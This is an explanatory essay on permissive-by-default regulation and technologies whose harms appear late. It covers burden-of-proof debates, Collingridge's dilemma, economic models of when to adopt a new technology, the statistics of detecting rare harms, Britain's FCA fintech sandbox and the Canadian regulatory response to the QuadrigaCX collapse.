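# How permissive-by-default regimes have handled technologies whose harms appear late

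## What is a permissive-by-default regime, and what counts as catching a harm in time?

A permissive-by-default regime is a set of rules under which a new product or activity may start without prior approval unless something specifically forbids it. Under a permission-first regime, an authority must approve the product or activity before it can start. In most countries a firm can bring out a new kitchen gadget or phone app without asking anyone, but it needs a licence for a new medicine, airliner or nuclear reactor.

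Permissive regimes rely on bans, recalls, new rules and lawsuits to correct harms after launch. This can work well when harms appear quickly. It works less well when a harm is late, meaning that nobody can see it at launch because it is rare, slow to develop, dependent on scale, or caused by later uses of the product. By the time good evidence exists, the product may have millions of users and an industry built around it.

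### Who must prove what, and when

The two defaults differ more in who bears the burden of proof than in how much they regulate. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, contrasted "standard setting", in which a business carries on until an agency tells it to change, with "screening", in which the business must ask permission before it begins. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, sets standards, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens. The two agencies deal with chemically similar poisons, but a lack of evidence affects them in opposite ways. Courts throw out an OSHA standard if the agency cannot show enough danger, whereas the FDA can plead complete ignorance of a hazard and still win in court if the applicant cannot show enough safety.

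OSHA once tried to shift the burden of proof to employers. It planned to keep any chemical that had caused cancer in test animals out of workplaces unless employers could prove the exposure safe, and it applied similar reasoning to its limit on benzene. In 1980 the Supreme Court rejected this approach and ruled that OSHA itself had to demonstrate a "significant risk."

As Huber noted, there is often a wide gap between "shown to be safe" and "shown to be dangerous." The default determines whether products in that gap can be sold. Products with late harms start there because nobody has shown them to be safe and their harms have not yet appeared. A permissive default lets people buy them, while a rule requiring permission first delays them, along with harmless products that look the same at launch.

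The burden of proof also determines who pays for the evidence. In Huber's example, a manufacturer that must spend $20 million on tests to license a pesticide will never submit one that would earn only $19 million, even if it is completely safe. This was part of his argument against screening, which he thought kept safer new products off the market. Under standard setting, the agency pays for the research, and the firm gains from every month of delay.

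A law can appear to require permission first but be permissive in practice. Huber counted new industrial chemicals among the things that American law screens, because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the task of screening them. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, focused on the burden of proof in the same statute. The EPA had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and the law required no routine risk assessment from anyone. Sachs thought this had crippled chemical regulation and wanted a licensing system instead. Sachs is more persuasive on how to classify the law, because a regime is permissive by default if the agency must prove danger, whatever forms the firm has to file.

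The state also intervenes at different times. Courts came first historically, and they acted after the injury. Agencies that set standards act once a pattern of harm is clear, and screening agencies act before there is any pattern. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, put liability, withdrawal and authorization in much the same historical order and compared how far different fields rely on each. Ordinary consumer products face little prior approval and little regulation of withdrawal, so liability matters most. Medicines go through clinical trials first and some surveillance afterward, and liability is rare. Aircraft fall in between, with a certification process that Henry and colleagues class as lenient.

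### Forms of the permissive default

The simplest permissive default is to have no rules aimed at the product. General law still applies, so an injured customer can sue. But the customer has to prove actual harm, because courts, as Huber points out, do not compensate people for a risk that never injured them. The customer also has to prove what caused the harm, which is very hard when an illness appears twenty years later and has several possible causes.

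A negative list makes the default explicit. The government lists what it prohibits or restricts and allows everything else. China keeps such a list for market access, and the April 2025 version has 106 items, according to China Daily's *Negative list updated to further ease market access* (2025). Every type of business may enter fields outside the list on equal terms. Businesses are barred from some listed fields and need government approval to enter the others, so the fields that need approval are permission-first exceptions within a permissive regime.

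Lists of this sort govern who may enter a market. Officials created them to open sectors to private and foreign firms, not to detect dangerous technologies. China Daily cited an official who took the fall from 151 items in 2018 to 106 as evidence that a shorter list makes the market more dynamic. That is a reasonable way to judge economic policy, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice a hazard in a field the list leaves open.

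American car makers work under self-certification with later recall. They certify that their own vehicles meet written safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues no approvals. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency checks compliance. Each year it buys new cars from ordinary dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. An apparent failure leads to an investigation, in which the manufacturer may examine the failed car and question the laboratory's staff. The agency may then write to the manufacturer to indicate a recall. If the manufacturer doesn't announce one, the agency can make an initial decision of noncompliance, but it must hold a public hearing before making a final decision. Drivers keep using the cars during this process. The tests compare cars only with existing standards, so a hazard that no standard describes has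 to be discovered another way.

The last form, the regulatory sandbox, differs from the others. In a sandbox, selected firms try a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes it as a supervised space for testing a product before it goes on the market. In December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that participating firms may receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

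A regulatory sandbox is usually a waiver within a permission-first system, because firms would otherwise need a full licence. Firms must apply to enter, and the regulator chooses which ones to admit. Politicians nevertheless like to present sandboxes as the model of permissive regulation.

### Why some harms appear late

Rarity is the easiest cause to put into numbers. Suppose that one phone charger in 10,000 catches fire. A maker who tests 1,000 chargers has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a fire, and would have to test roughly 30,000 to raise that chance to 95 percent. If the maker sells a million, about a hundred will catch fire. The problem is worse in complex systems such as power grids and airlines. Most people who work with them will never experience a severe failure, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage the hazards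 of new technology.

Some harms take years to appear. A smoker usually feels well for the first ten years, and lung cancer tends to come decades after the first cigarette. Adding more people to a short trial does not help detect such a harm, because the illness takes time to develop.

A technology can cause a harm at scale that no single unit causes. Exhaust that would disperse if it came from one car can turn into smog when it comes from a whole city's cars. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust only in the 1950s, when cars already filled the city's roads.

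Harms can also appear late because people find new uses for a technology. People bought early smartphones for calls, messages and the web, and some then began to read messages while driving. This dangerous habit formed after the phones had spread. *Social Control of Technological Risks* predicts this pattern especially for innovations that give people a general capability with many uses.

These causes need different remedies. An authority that demands proof before launch can require a larger trial to catch rare harms or a longer one to catch slow harms, but neither would have revealed the smog or the danger of texting while driving. Harms that come from scale or later use mostly appear in real use, so a permission-first regime may miss them too.

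### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, stated the general problem in its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the effects to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

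Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now that everyone can see the damage, change is hard. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates the argument as a choice between predicting consequences, which fails because predictions are unreliable, and reacting to them, which fails because the technology has become hard to change. Permissive regimes rely on being able to react, rather than on prediction as permission-first regimes do.

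The rigidity has several sources. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Firms and users also acquire a stake in keeping things as they are. Huber, who disliked early regulation, saw the same problem in legislatures, because established products have "identifiable and self-aware constituencies", whereas consumers who lose a product before it reaches them never find out. Under a permissive default, a product whose harm appears late is usually established before anyone tries to restrict it. Legal scholars add the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats as compounding Collingridge's dilemma.

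*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not believe control was impossible, although his dilemma, taken literally, implies that it is. The history does not support that literal reading either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds that regulators in rich democracies did fairly well when a new product did harm in a familiar way, as when a new industrial process released known pollutants. They also did well in civil aviation, where failures are hard to predict but a limited number of competent operators can build in many layers of precaution. They struggled when the mechanism of harm was newly discovered. Scientists at first disagreed in good faith, firms with something to lose joined the dispute, and the law often had no suitable tool. According to the article, a new mechanism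 of harm should predict delay better than a new technology does. The article also lists artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and several other fields as so loosely defined that regulators may aim at the wrong thing.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the damage is small and just as quick and cheap to undo. Croy objected that ease of correction costs money and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on it. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, since neither the foresight nor the means existed. Croy also thought Collingridge too gloomy about prediction, because anyone in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. The objection about cost is serious for a developer who must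 choose in advance. It matters less for someone using Collingridge's criterion to judge a regime in hindsight, when the dates of discovery and correction are on record.

### Detection lag, response lag and "in time"

The detection lag is the time from launch to the first credible public or official warning of a harm. The response lag is the time from that warning to binding action that reduces the harm. A warning is credible if it comes with evidence that others can check, such as a published study or an official report. Binding action is a measure the firm must obey, such as a ban, an enforceable rule or a court order. Hearings, guidance and voluntary promises do not end the response lag.

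A long detection lag suggests that nobody knew about the harm, perhaps because nobody was required to look for it. If the response lag is long, somebody knew about it but the authorities were unable or unwilling to act.

Counting years can mislead because exposure (the number of people a product has reached, or the amount it has been used) seldom grows evenly. If a product has a detection lag of eight years and a response lag of two, a fifth of the total exposure falls within the response lag when use stays constant, but three quarters does when use doubles every year. A ban that comes two years after the warning may therefore look prompt even though most of the damage occurred during those two years.

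A regime catches a harm in time if it takes binding action before the product has done most of the harm it would eventually have done, or while people can still reverse or compensate for that harm. Eventual harm includes injuries that have not yet appeared, so if a slow poison has already reached most of the people it would ever reach, a ban is late even if few of them are ill. Eventual harm also includes whatever the action prevented. Nobody can observe that, so close cases will always be open to argument, but a ban that comes decades after use has peaked is clearly late.

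Harms range from an unfair bank fee, which can be refunded in full, to a death, which can't be reversed or fully compensated. Recalls fall in between. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* puts the completion rate for American car recalls between 2010 and 2014 at 67 percent, which left many defective vehicles on the road.

Judging regulators only by how quickly they catch harms ignores the useful products they block or delay. A regulator that banned every product at the first rumour of harm would pass this test every time. Huber complained that American drug licensing made patients wait years for uniquely effective medicines that other countries had already approved.

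## When does it make sense to allow first and correct later?

Huber complained that caution deprives people of useful products. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further and argued that too much caution makes people less safe. He makes the best case for a permissive default because he takes safety as the goal and still concludes that people should usually be free to try things.

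### Safety by trial and error

Wildavsky's *Trial Without Error* (1979) is a letter to *American Scientist*, dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He wrote that the first models of a technology are rarely reliable, and that engineers find the faults through use and later builders benefit from the repairs. He argued that if a rule allowed no trial without a guarantee against error, engineers would have fewer mistakes to learn from and old faults would stay uncorrected. He thought the steam engine would never have survived such a rule.

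He also worried that only large organisations could afford to comply. To prove that no harm will occur, a developer has to rule out an endless list of imagined dangers. Small firms drop out, and society comes to depend on fewer technologies. When an unexpected danger arrives, people have fewer alternatives and less money left to respond with.

Wildavsky called the effort to prevent dangers in advance "anticipation" and the capacity to overcome them after they occur "resilience." He wanted society to balance the two by guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous threats. He would even have limited nuclear power if it had seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because resilience depends on variety.

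Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which Short (1990) reviewed at length in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. He preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. Late harms fail the first test almost by definition, so his rule leaves them to resilience. But resilience depends on people noticing errors, and a late harm may go unnoticed for years.

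Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned Wildavsky's thinking into a rule for legislators that he calls "permissionless innovation." In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he defined it as letting people experiment with new technologies and business models by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) added that rules written in advance miss unexpected harms and block products that would have been harmless. He pointed to lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law as ways to deal with harms that do occur.

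Thierer also cited a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68 percent of American federal regulations had never been updated. He took this as a reason not to write rules early. The finding also counts against his proposal, because a government that seldom revisits its rules may be just as slow to correct problems with a product it has allowed.

Thierer makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He accepts the strictest controls for these, and he puts autonomous weapons in that class. However, he expects critics to prove the risk by weighing costs and benefits, so a slow-acting poison would pass his test when it first went on sale, before evidence of its harm had appeared.

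### The precautionary principle

The opposing view is the precautionary principle, which has more than twenty definitions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, does not mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

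Thierer's criticisms apply mainly to the strong version, which amounts to a permission-first regime. The weak version is compatible with a permissive default because it mostly requires a short response lag. A product may start freely, but the authorities should act on a credible warning of serious harm without waiting for certainty. Stirling (2016) defends precaution more broadly and attributes much of the criticism to the influence of powerful interests on regulation rather than to flaws in precaution.

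The main reply to Wildavsky is that people cannot learn from some errors in time, or cannot undo them. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, accepted that people normally make good decisions about complex problems by trial and error, but found several reasons why this works badly for environmental hazards. A single mistake can put billions of people at risk. Some damage is permanent or nearly so, and a contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover. Evidence also comes slowly, and persuasive proof that the pesticide DDT was harmful took some twenty-five years to accumulate. The United States also had more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use, too many for anyone to monitor them all.

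Morone and Woodhouse expected the United States to have a bad record with risky civilian technologies, but found that it had suffered no catastrophe from them, despite dire warnings. They allowed that this might be luck, or that some cancers might not have appeared yet. But they also found that regulators had improved on pure trial and error by limiting the worst possible damage, testing for hazards before experience revealed them, and trying to set priorities among risks. This approach is a good answer to both supporters and critics of trial and error, because it keeps the trials while making the errors smaller and easier to find.

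Short's review raises two further problems for Wildavsky. First, lawsuits, the main corrective tool in a permissive regime, had not deterred companies from causing injuries that stay latent for years. Second, many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had discovered through careful monitoring. Some of that monitoring might never have happened without activist governments, and people learn little from experience unless someone collects the data.

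### A model that favours waiting

Economists have modeled this dispute mathematically, which makes each side's assumptions easier to see. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case every sector using it suffers damage. Some of those sectors can switch back at once, but others are stuck with it.

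The result depends mostly on three assumptions. Damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, some adoption is irreversible, and people learn about the danger simply by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. The planner, an imaginary official who wants the best outcome for society as a whole, considers a disaster less likely after each year without one.

The planner lets a sector adopt the new technology when

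gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck with it after a disaster).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). The right-hand side shrinks as the planner grows more confident, and the left-hand side rises as the technology improves. Eventually every sector adopts, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest.

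In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent probability that the new technology will cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors that use the technology cannot switch back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

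A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses little of their value. With these numbers, the first sectors still adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. The faster-growing technology falls behind only later.

The 60-year figure depends a good deal on the parameter values chosen. In the model, adoption falls to zero as the new technology's growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future, and the 3.8 percent growth rate is very close to the 4 percent discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman chose. The figure also depends on the assumption that damage grows with capability. When they hold damage fixed instead, in their *Online Appendix* (2024), optimal adoption is much faster, and a higher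 growth rate speeds it up.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector but cannot change which sectors adopt first, and the sectors most dangerous to society may be the ones where firms have the least to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors for a time and leaving the others free to use it. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though it works more like a temporary negative list.

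### A model that favours trying

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover a harm only by using the technology, and that more use makes discovery more likely. In his two-period model, the planner chooses how widely to adopt the technology, sees whether any harm comes to light, and then chooses again.

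Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent. A planner who can withdraw the technology later may adopt even if the chance is 30 percent. Full adoption then has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period (1 minus 30 percent of 4), but it shows whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it. If it is harmless, the planner keeps it and gains another 1 in the second period, which adds 0.63 to the expected total (70 percent of 0.9). The expected total is a gain of 0.43, so adopting is better than not adopting.

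In this example trying pays up to a chance of harm of about 39 percent. (The general formula in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 61 percent, but it has a minus sign where his own payoffs imply a plus.)

If the planner cannot withdraw the technology, the best choice at a 30 percent chance of harm changes to staying out, because full adoption would lose 0.38 over the two periods and partial adoption would also lose. At 20 percent, the planner does best to start at about 69 percent of full scale and wait to learn more, whereas a planner with no prospect of learning would adopt fully immediately. However, irreversibility does not always favour caution. At 27 percent, the planner would refuse the technology if there were nothing to learn, but the value of learning justifies starting at about 45 percent of full scale.

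Gans then used Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption in his own model. He called it "lab learning" because evidence arrives even if no one adopts the technology. This removes the reason to hurry, so the planner at 30 percent waits a period for the lab's results even when adoption is reversible. When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of lab results can delay it but not speed it up. The two papers therefore differ mainly in where they assume evidence comes from. Reversibility determines how risky it is to gather evidence through use.

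Acemoglu and Lensman defended their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but conceded that early use might help people learn. Gans replied that laboratory tests reveal direct effects but miss what happens when many people change their behaviour, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test.

Smog from car exhaust fits Gans's model, because only mass use revealed it. A cancer that takes twenty years to develop fits neither of the two models well. Some people have to be exposed before anyone can learn of the harm, but launching widely doesn't reveal it any sooner and mainly adds victims.

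Detecting rare harms does require more users, but not a whole market. Gans tied the chance of discovery to the share of the economy that adopts a technology, but statistically it depends on the number of users. A release to 30,000 people reveals as much about a rare side effect whether the full market is one million people or one billion. The argument from learning therefore supports a limited launch with close monitoring better than a rapid one. Gans himself called for small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, in an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a similar policy from a different model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then uses the results to decide on public release or withdrawal.

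### How many users it takes to see a harm

If a harm affects each user independently with probability p, the chance that n users all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p, n must be about 3/p. This gives the 30,000 tests already mentioned for the phone charger that catches fire one time in 10,000, and about 300,000 users for a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

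The rule also works in reverse. If n users have had no incident, one can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/n. If 500 customers use a financial product in a six-month sandbox trial and nothing goes wrong, the trial rules out rates above about 0.6 percent. If the true rate is one in 500, such a trial still has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing, and a million customers would later produce about 2,000 cases. The trial would provide no evidence about harms that take longer than six months to appear, even with 50,000 customers.

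Even 3/p is a low estimate, because someone must also recognise the first case and report it. If only one victim in ten reports the harm, the trial needs ten times as many users.

Harms that resemble common misfortunes are far harder to find. Suppose that 1 percent of people develop some illness each year, and a product raises this to 1.1 percent, an extra risk of one in 1,000. A group of 3,000 users would probably include at least one person whom the product made ill, but nobody could distinguish that person from the thirty or so who would have fallen ill anyway. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, researchers would need about 163,000 users and as many non-users for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. This is one reason that harms from products that millions of people use can take so long to detect.

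### What growth does to the response lag

Products keep spreading while officials deliberate. If use doubles every d months and a ban comes L months after the warning, exposure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. If use doubles every six months and the ban takes 24 months, exposure grows 16-fold, and fifteen of every sixteen users at the time of the ban started after the warning.

Combining this with the 3/p rule gives a rough count of victims. When a product has 3/p users, about three of them have been harmed, whether the harm is common or rare. If officials receive a warning then and take 24 months to act, the 16-fold growth raises the number of victims to about 48. That may be tolerable for many products.

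The number of victims is much higher if the injury takes five years to appear. The product then spreads for 60 months before anyone falls ill and for another 24 months before the ban. The number of users doubles fourteen times, growing by a factor of 16,384. About 49,000 people are eventually injured, most of whom still feel well on the day of the ban. If the product injures one user in 1,000, it has about 49 million users by then. Growth usually slows before a product has doubled that many times, because markets fill up, but popular phone apps have gone well past 49 million users.

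The multiplier depends only on the ratio of the response lag, L, to the doubling time, d. Halving the response lag to 12 months cuts the multiplier from 16 to 4, and so does slowing growth so that use doubles once a year. A regulator who cannot act faster can get the same protection by capping the number of users until more evidence is available.

### Conditions for a safe permissive default

A permissive default is reasonably safe when people can see the harm and reverse it, use grows slowly, and an authority can act.

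A harm is visible when it follows soon after use, looks different from ordinary misfortune, and is noticed by someone who keeps records. Food poisoning at a restaurant usually meets these conditions, but a slight rise in heart attacks among millions of customers does not, unless post-market surveillance (the systematic collection of data on a product's effects once it is in use) can detect it.

Reversibility depends on whether people can stop using a product and whether they can repair the injuries it has caused. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives examples of products that were easy or hard to stop using. Governments were able to move drivers from leaded to unleaded petrol and manufacturers away from ozone-damaging refrigerants because substitutes existed or research could produce them. Replacing petrol cars with electric ones proved much harder because petrol engines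 had decades of development behind them. Even a successful switch only prevents further exposure, so unleaded petrol did not help people whom lead had already poisoned.

Whether growth counts as slow depends on how long it takes to respond to a harm. A product whose use doubles every five years leaves time for a two-year inquiry, during which exposure rises by about a third. Some products leave almost no time, such as ChatGPT, which Gans noted had reached 100 million users two months after launch.

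Both economic models assume the last condition holds. Once the planner learns of the harm, every sector that can stop using the technology does so immediately. Real authorities need the legal, political and managerial means to adopt a response and carry it out, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls control capacity. An agency with evidence of harm may lack the power to order a recall, or have too few staff to use that power against a popular product.

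Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. For example, a slow response does limited damage when the harm is a bank fee that can be refunded. When several conditions fail together, the obvious alternative is to require proof of safety before launch, except for products whose harms arise only in wide use. For those products, capping early use protects more people than either an open launch or a laboratory test, provided that someone follows the early users for long enough.

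## Did fintech sandboxes reveal harms early?

A regulatory sandbox resembles the capped, closely watched launch that suits products whose harms appear only in real use. Finance has used sandboxes the longest. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first in 2016. More than fifty countries have since copied it, often to encourage fintech firms, which build financial services on new technology.

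### How the British sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the procedure. An applicant must show that it provides or supports a financial service in Britain, that its idea is genuinely new and that consumers would benefit. It must also need a live test and be ready to run one. The FCA assigns each admitted firm a case officer, who helps design the test and explains which rules apply.

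Most of the early participants were start-ups without a licence, so the FCA usually gave them a restricted authorisation. This is a real licence, but its requirements are scaled to the test and the firm may do only a limited amount of business. The FCA can also waive particular rules, give a firm individual guidance, or issue a "no enforcement action" letter.

A test period lasts six months. The firm must have an exit plan that lets it close the test at any point with little harm to customers, and it must file a final report before it leaves. Many firms then seek full authorisation.

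The FCA adds safeguards to suit each product. Several firms tested sending money abroad by turning pounds into a digital currency and then into the recipient's currency. In many of these tests the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if money went missing. Firms that offered automated financial advice usually needed a qualified adviser to check the software's recommendations. In one test, customers received the software's report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

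These tests revealed some problems. The money-transfer firms faced swings in the value of digital currencies, uncertain transfer times and a shortage of exchanges, and the FCA warned that they would have to manage these risks before expanding. Such problems show up within hours or days, whereas bad pension advice can look sensible to an adviser today and leave the customer short of money in twenty years.

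Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95 percent of its value interest-free. The FCA required the firm to hold extra capital to cover those loans. Six months of trading can show whether the firm usually sells on time, but not how it would cope if house prices fell across the country and many customers claimed loans at once. The cap on business also makes rare harms less likely to appear during the test, by the 3/p rule, so the sandbox is best at finding harms that are common and appear quickly.

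### What the FCA counted

The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied in the first two rounds. When it wrote its report, 41 of them had tested a product or were still testing. The other nine could not start, for reasons such as failing to secure a partner.

The FCA judged the first year a success, mostly on commercial grounds. Three quarters of the firms in the first round completed their tests. About 90 percent of those were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40 percent had received investment during or after the test. About a third of the firms that tested in that round had substantially changed their business model as a result.

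The FCA's evidence on consumer protection was weaker. It reported that every test had followed the standard safeguards and that it had worked with firms to design extra ones. One firm had used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. These facts show that the FCA took precautions, but not how many customers lost money or complained, or what happened to customers after the firms left the sandbox.

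The latest figures are of the same kind. The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, published in 2026, counts 194 applications in 2025 to the sandbox and a related advice service, 49 percent more than in 2024. About half were for the sandbox, which accepted 13 percent of them, or roughly a dozen firms. The FCA accepted 34 percent in the first two rounds.

The FCA often turns away "buy now, pay later" credit and lending between individuals from its sandbox when the product has become conventional or its benefit to consumers is unclear. Such firms may be better suited to ordinary licensing. But this means the FCA tends to stop observing a type of product through the sandbox as the product becomes common, which is when harms that depend on scale would appear.

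The FCA (2026) reported in November that about 71 percent of past sandbox participants were still active in September, and that 37 percent of recent applications involved AI. It is now studying whether these firms have succeeded commercially and whether they still sell what they tested. Survival is a poor guide to safety, because a firm can prosper while mistreating customers and can go bankrupt for reasons unrelated to customer harm.

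No public data show how many customers of British sandbox firms were harmed, during the tests or later, or how they fared compared with customers of similar firms outside the sandbox. Nobody can therefore calculate how long harms went undetected, or tell from the public record whether the sandbox prevented a good deal of harm or missed it.

### What the funding studies measured

Economists have had better data on the finances of sandbox firms than on any harm they caused. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studies firms that the FCA admitted in five rounds between November 2016 and April 2019. It compares firms already in the sandbox with those yet to enter, using a sample of 56 firms that excludes large firms and those with incomplete records. It also matches 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintech firms of similar age, industry and location that never took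 part.

In both comparisons, firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size, and were about 50 percent more likely to raise money in a given quarter.

The results are good evidence that funding rose, but the 15 percent figure is less precise than it looks. Firms raised nothing in about 94 percent of the quarters, and Cornelli and colleagues handled the zeros by taking the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, a change in that logarithm can't be reliably read as a percentage change in funding. If firms raised money 50 percent more often, the average amount raised per quarter should also have risen by about 50 percent, rather than 15, unless the deals got smaller.

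The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, about as long as a test lasts, so much of the money arrived before investors could have seen a final result. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that investors treat admission as a certificate of quality. The effect was larger for young and small firms, which investors know least about, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance.

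If people take participation in a sandbox as regulatory approval, the sandbox can make a product spread faster before anyone has learned much about its long-term effects. The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which supervises investment dealers, has tried to prevent this by forbidding firms in its newer sandbox to describe participation as regulatory approval or use it in promotion.

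Other researchers doubt that participants gain much from the sandbox itself. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that sandbox firms did better than matched firms outside it, but no better after taking part than before. This suggests that stronger firms applied or that the FCA selected them. The paper did find a benefit for other companies. When one start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in the same industry and existing ones raised more money.

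Cornelli and colleagues warned against reading their result as proof of good policy. They wrote that it did not "necessarily imply that sandboxes are unambiguously welfare-enhancing", since sandboxes cost money to run, and consumers' welfare and financial stability also matter. They thought it was too early to measure either. The final version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), added that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents, but these are still benefits to the firms.

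### Crypto platforms in Canada

Canada provides a more direct test because its regulators used a sandbox to work out how to oversee a new industry, online crypto platforms. These platforms let people trade assets such as Bitcoin, and customers often leave both their money and their coins in the platform's care. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the joint body of the provincial regulators, launched its sandbox on 23 February 2017, according to the compliance publisher First Reference. Businesses that deal in securities, such as shares and bonds, normally have to register, but the sandbox could exempt a firm from some of the requirements.

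QuadrigaCX, once Canada's largest crypto platform, never joined the sandbox. It opened in December 2013 and did not register with any securities regulator. Its founder, Gerald Cotten, died in December 2018, and the platform shut down the next month, owing about C$215 million to more than 76,000 clients. Investigators at the Ontario Securities Commission later found that Cotten had credited himself with money and coins that did not exist, traded them with clients, and paid withdrawals from other clients' deposits. Clients lost at least C$169 million.

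Quadriga's fraud became public about five years after the platform launched, and only because it had run out of money. The sandbox had been open for almost two of those years. An audit comparing Quadriga's holdings with its debts would probably have revealed the gap much earlier, but nobody had required one.

Regulators then published a consultation paper on crypto platforms on 14 March 2019. In January 2020 they issued guidance that securities law generally covers a platform that keeps control of clients' assets until the clients ask to withdraw them, as the Ontario commission, or OSC, explained in its lessons from the collapse. Neither document placed new binding conditions on a particular platform. The CSA list of decisions includes one dated 7 August 2020 for Wealthsimple, the first platform to register. The first tailored conditions therefore came about nineteen months after the collapse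 and applied to a single firm.

Registration took far longer to reach the rest of the industry. Canadian regulators announced a crackdown in the spring of 2021. More than eight months later, only six crypto platforms had registered, while The Logic's *Crypto has a reputation for being hostile to regulation* reported that hundreds of unregistered ones were active in the country. In August 2022, the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) announced that it expected platforms awaiting registration to sign undertakings about how they would operate in the meantime. The law firm Torys (2022) counted nine registered platforms by that October.

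In February 2023, after several large platforms had failed or run into trouble, the CSA demanded stricter undertakings from platforms, four years after Quadriga's collapse. Platforms that refused had to stop operating in Canada or face enforcement, according to the law firm Dentons. *To Be or Not to Be a Security* (2024), by the law firm Cassels, describes the case of CoinField, a platform that ran from 2018 to 2023 and took deposits from 21 people in Ontario who were unable to withdraw them.

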